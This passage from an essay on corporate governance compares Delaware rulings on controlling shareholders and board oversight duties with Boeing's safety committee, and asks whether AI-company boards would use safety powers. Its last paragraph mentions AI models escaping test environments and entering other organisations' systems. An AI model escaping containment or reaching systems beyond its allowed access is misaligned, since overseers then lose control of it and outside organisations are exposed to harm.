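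A recent Delaware ruling shows why a committee's approval alone is weak evidence of how it bargained. On 16 October 2026, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster temporarily blocked a plan that would have let the founders of the internet company Cloudflare sell shares while keeping voting control, even though the company had a special committee. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026) explains that the ruling drew attention for its treatment of alleged improper influence on the committee and a lack of good faith.

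The other case concerned R1 RCM, where an investor with about 29.4 percent of the shares had a contractual right to nominate most of the board. The investor and another firm bought the company without making the deal depend on a vote of the unconnected shareholders. Legal 500's *Delaware’s New Safe Harbor Statute* (2026) reports that the investor's unused rights to buy more shares did not count as votes, but a contractual right over the board can still make a minority investor a controlling shareholder.

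By that definition, the OpenAI Foundation would count as a controlling shareholder with a 26 percent stake, because it appoints the company's directors. Microsoft, with roughly 27 percent, probably would not, because it has no right to appoint directors and holds less than a third of the votes. Microsoft's licence and computing power gave it much of its influence over OpenAI, but the definition, as Legal 500 summarises it, does not mention them.

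The buyout evidence supports giving a safety committee the power to refuse a release, not just comment on it. It is much weaker evidence on whether directors who depend on a founder's votes, as Bebchuk and Hamdani describe, would use that power to protect people who hold no shares. Even if the committees at SpaceX and Tesla bargained hard, that would therefore be little evidence of how either board would handle a risky version of Grok.

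### Boeing before and after its safety committee

The aircraft maker Boeing is a closer comparison, because people outside the company died and shareholders then sued over the board's supervision. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the role of the regulator, which had let Boeing check its own aircraft.

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and not to ignore its warnings. For a long time this duty was almost impossible to enforce, but in 2019 the state's supreme court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell. The company's contaminated ice cream had killed three people, and its board had no food safety committee.

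In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss safety regularly, and that they had no procedure requiring managers to bring them safety problems. Zurn had to assume these allegations were true at that stage, and she let the claim against the directors proceed.

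The parties settled two months later for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to create an office where employees could raise concerns.

Boeing created its Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the second crash but two years before Zurn's ruling, so the ruling cannot have been the cause. But lawsuits and official investigations were already putting pressure on the board.

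On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. The next month, a group of experts convened by the aviation regulator reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

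These events could be evidence that the committee did little. After more than four years of its supervision, the same family of aircraft had a serious failure, and warnings from the factory still did not reliably reach people higher in the company. The committee may have improved what directors discussed without changing how people built aircraft.

Defenders of the Boeing committee can point out that the crashes involved flight-control software and what Boeing told regulators and pilots about it, while the panel came loose because of poor factory work. Part-time directors cannot check all the work done in a factory, and nobody can count the accidents the committee helped to prevent. It may also have inherited problems that take longer than four years to fix.

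The Boeing case can't show which reading is right, because nobody can observe what would have happened there without a committee. Better evidence would come from inside the company, such as which defects employees reported to the committee, whether it slowed production, and what managers changed because of it. The expert panel's findings support a narrower conclusion, that a committee is of limited use if employees are afraid to report what they see. OpenAI's former safety researchers raised a similar concern after their dismissal.

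Boeing's shareholders also had stronger reasons to care about safety than an AI company's investors may have. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, so the crashes cost Boeing billions. An AI developer might profit from a model for months before anyone traced a harm to it. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model also does not need certification from American regulators before its release.

At Boeing, the settlement money went to the company, and the families of the people killed had to bring their own claims. The duty to monitor protects outsiders only indirectly, by making directors fear a shareholder lawsuit. A private AI company with a few large owners may have no shareholder willing to sue.

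The rulings could still affect how directors at Delaware companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic respond to incidents. Those directors now know that models have escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems, so if they ignore the next warning, they will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risk.
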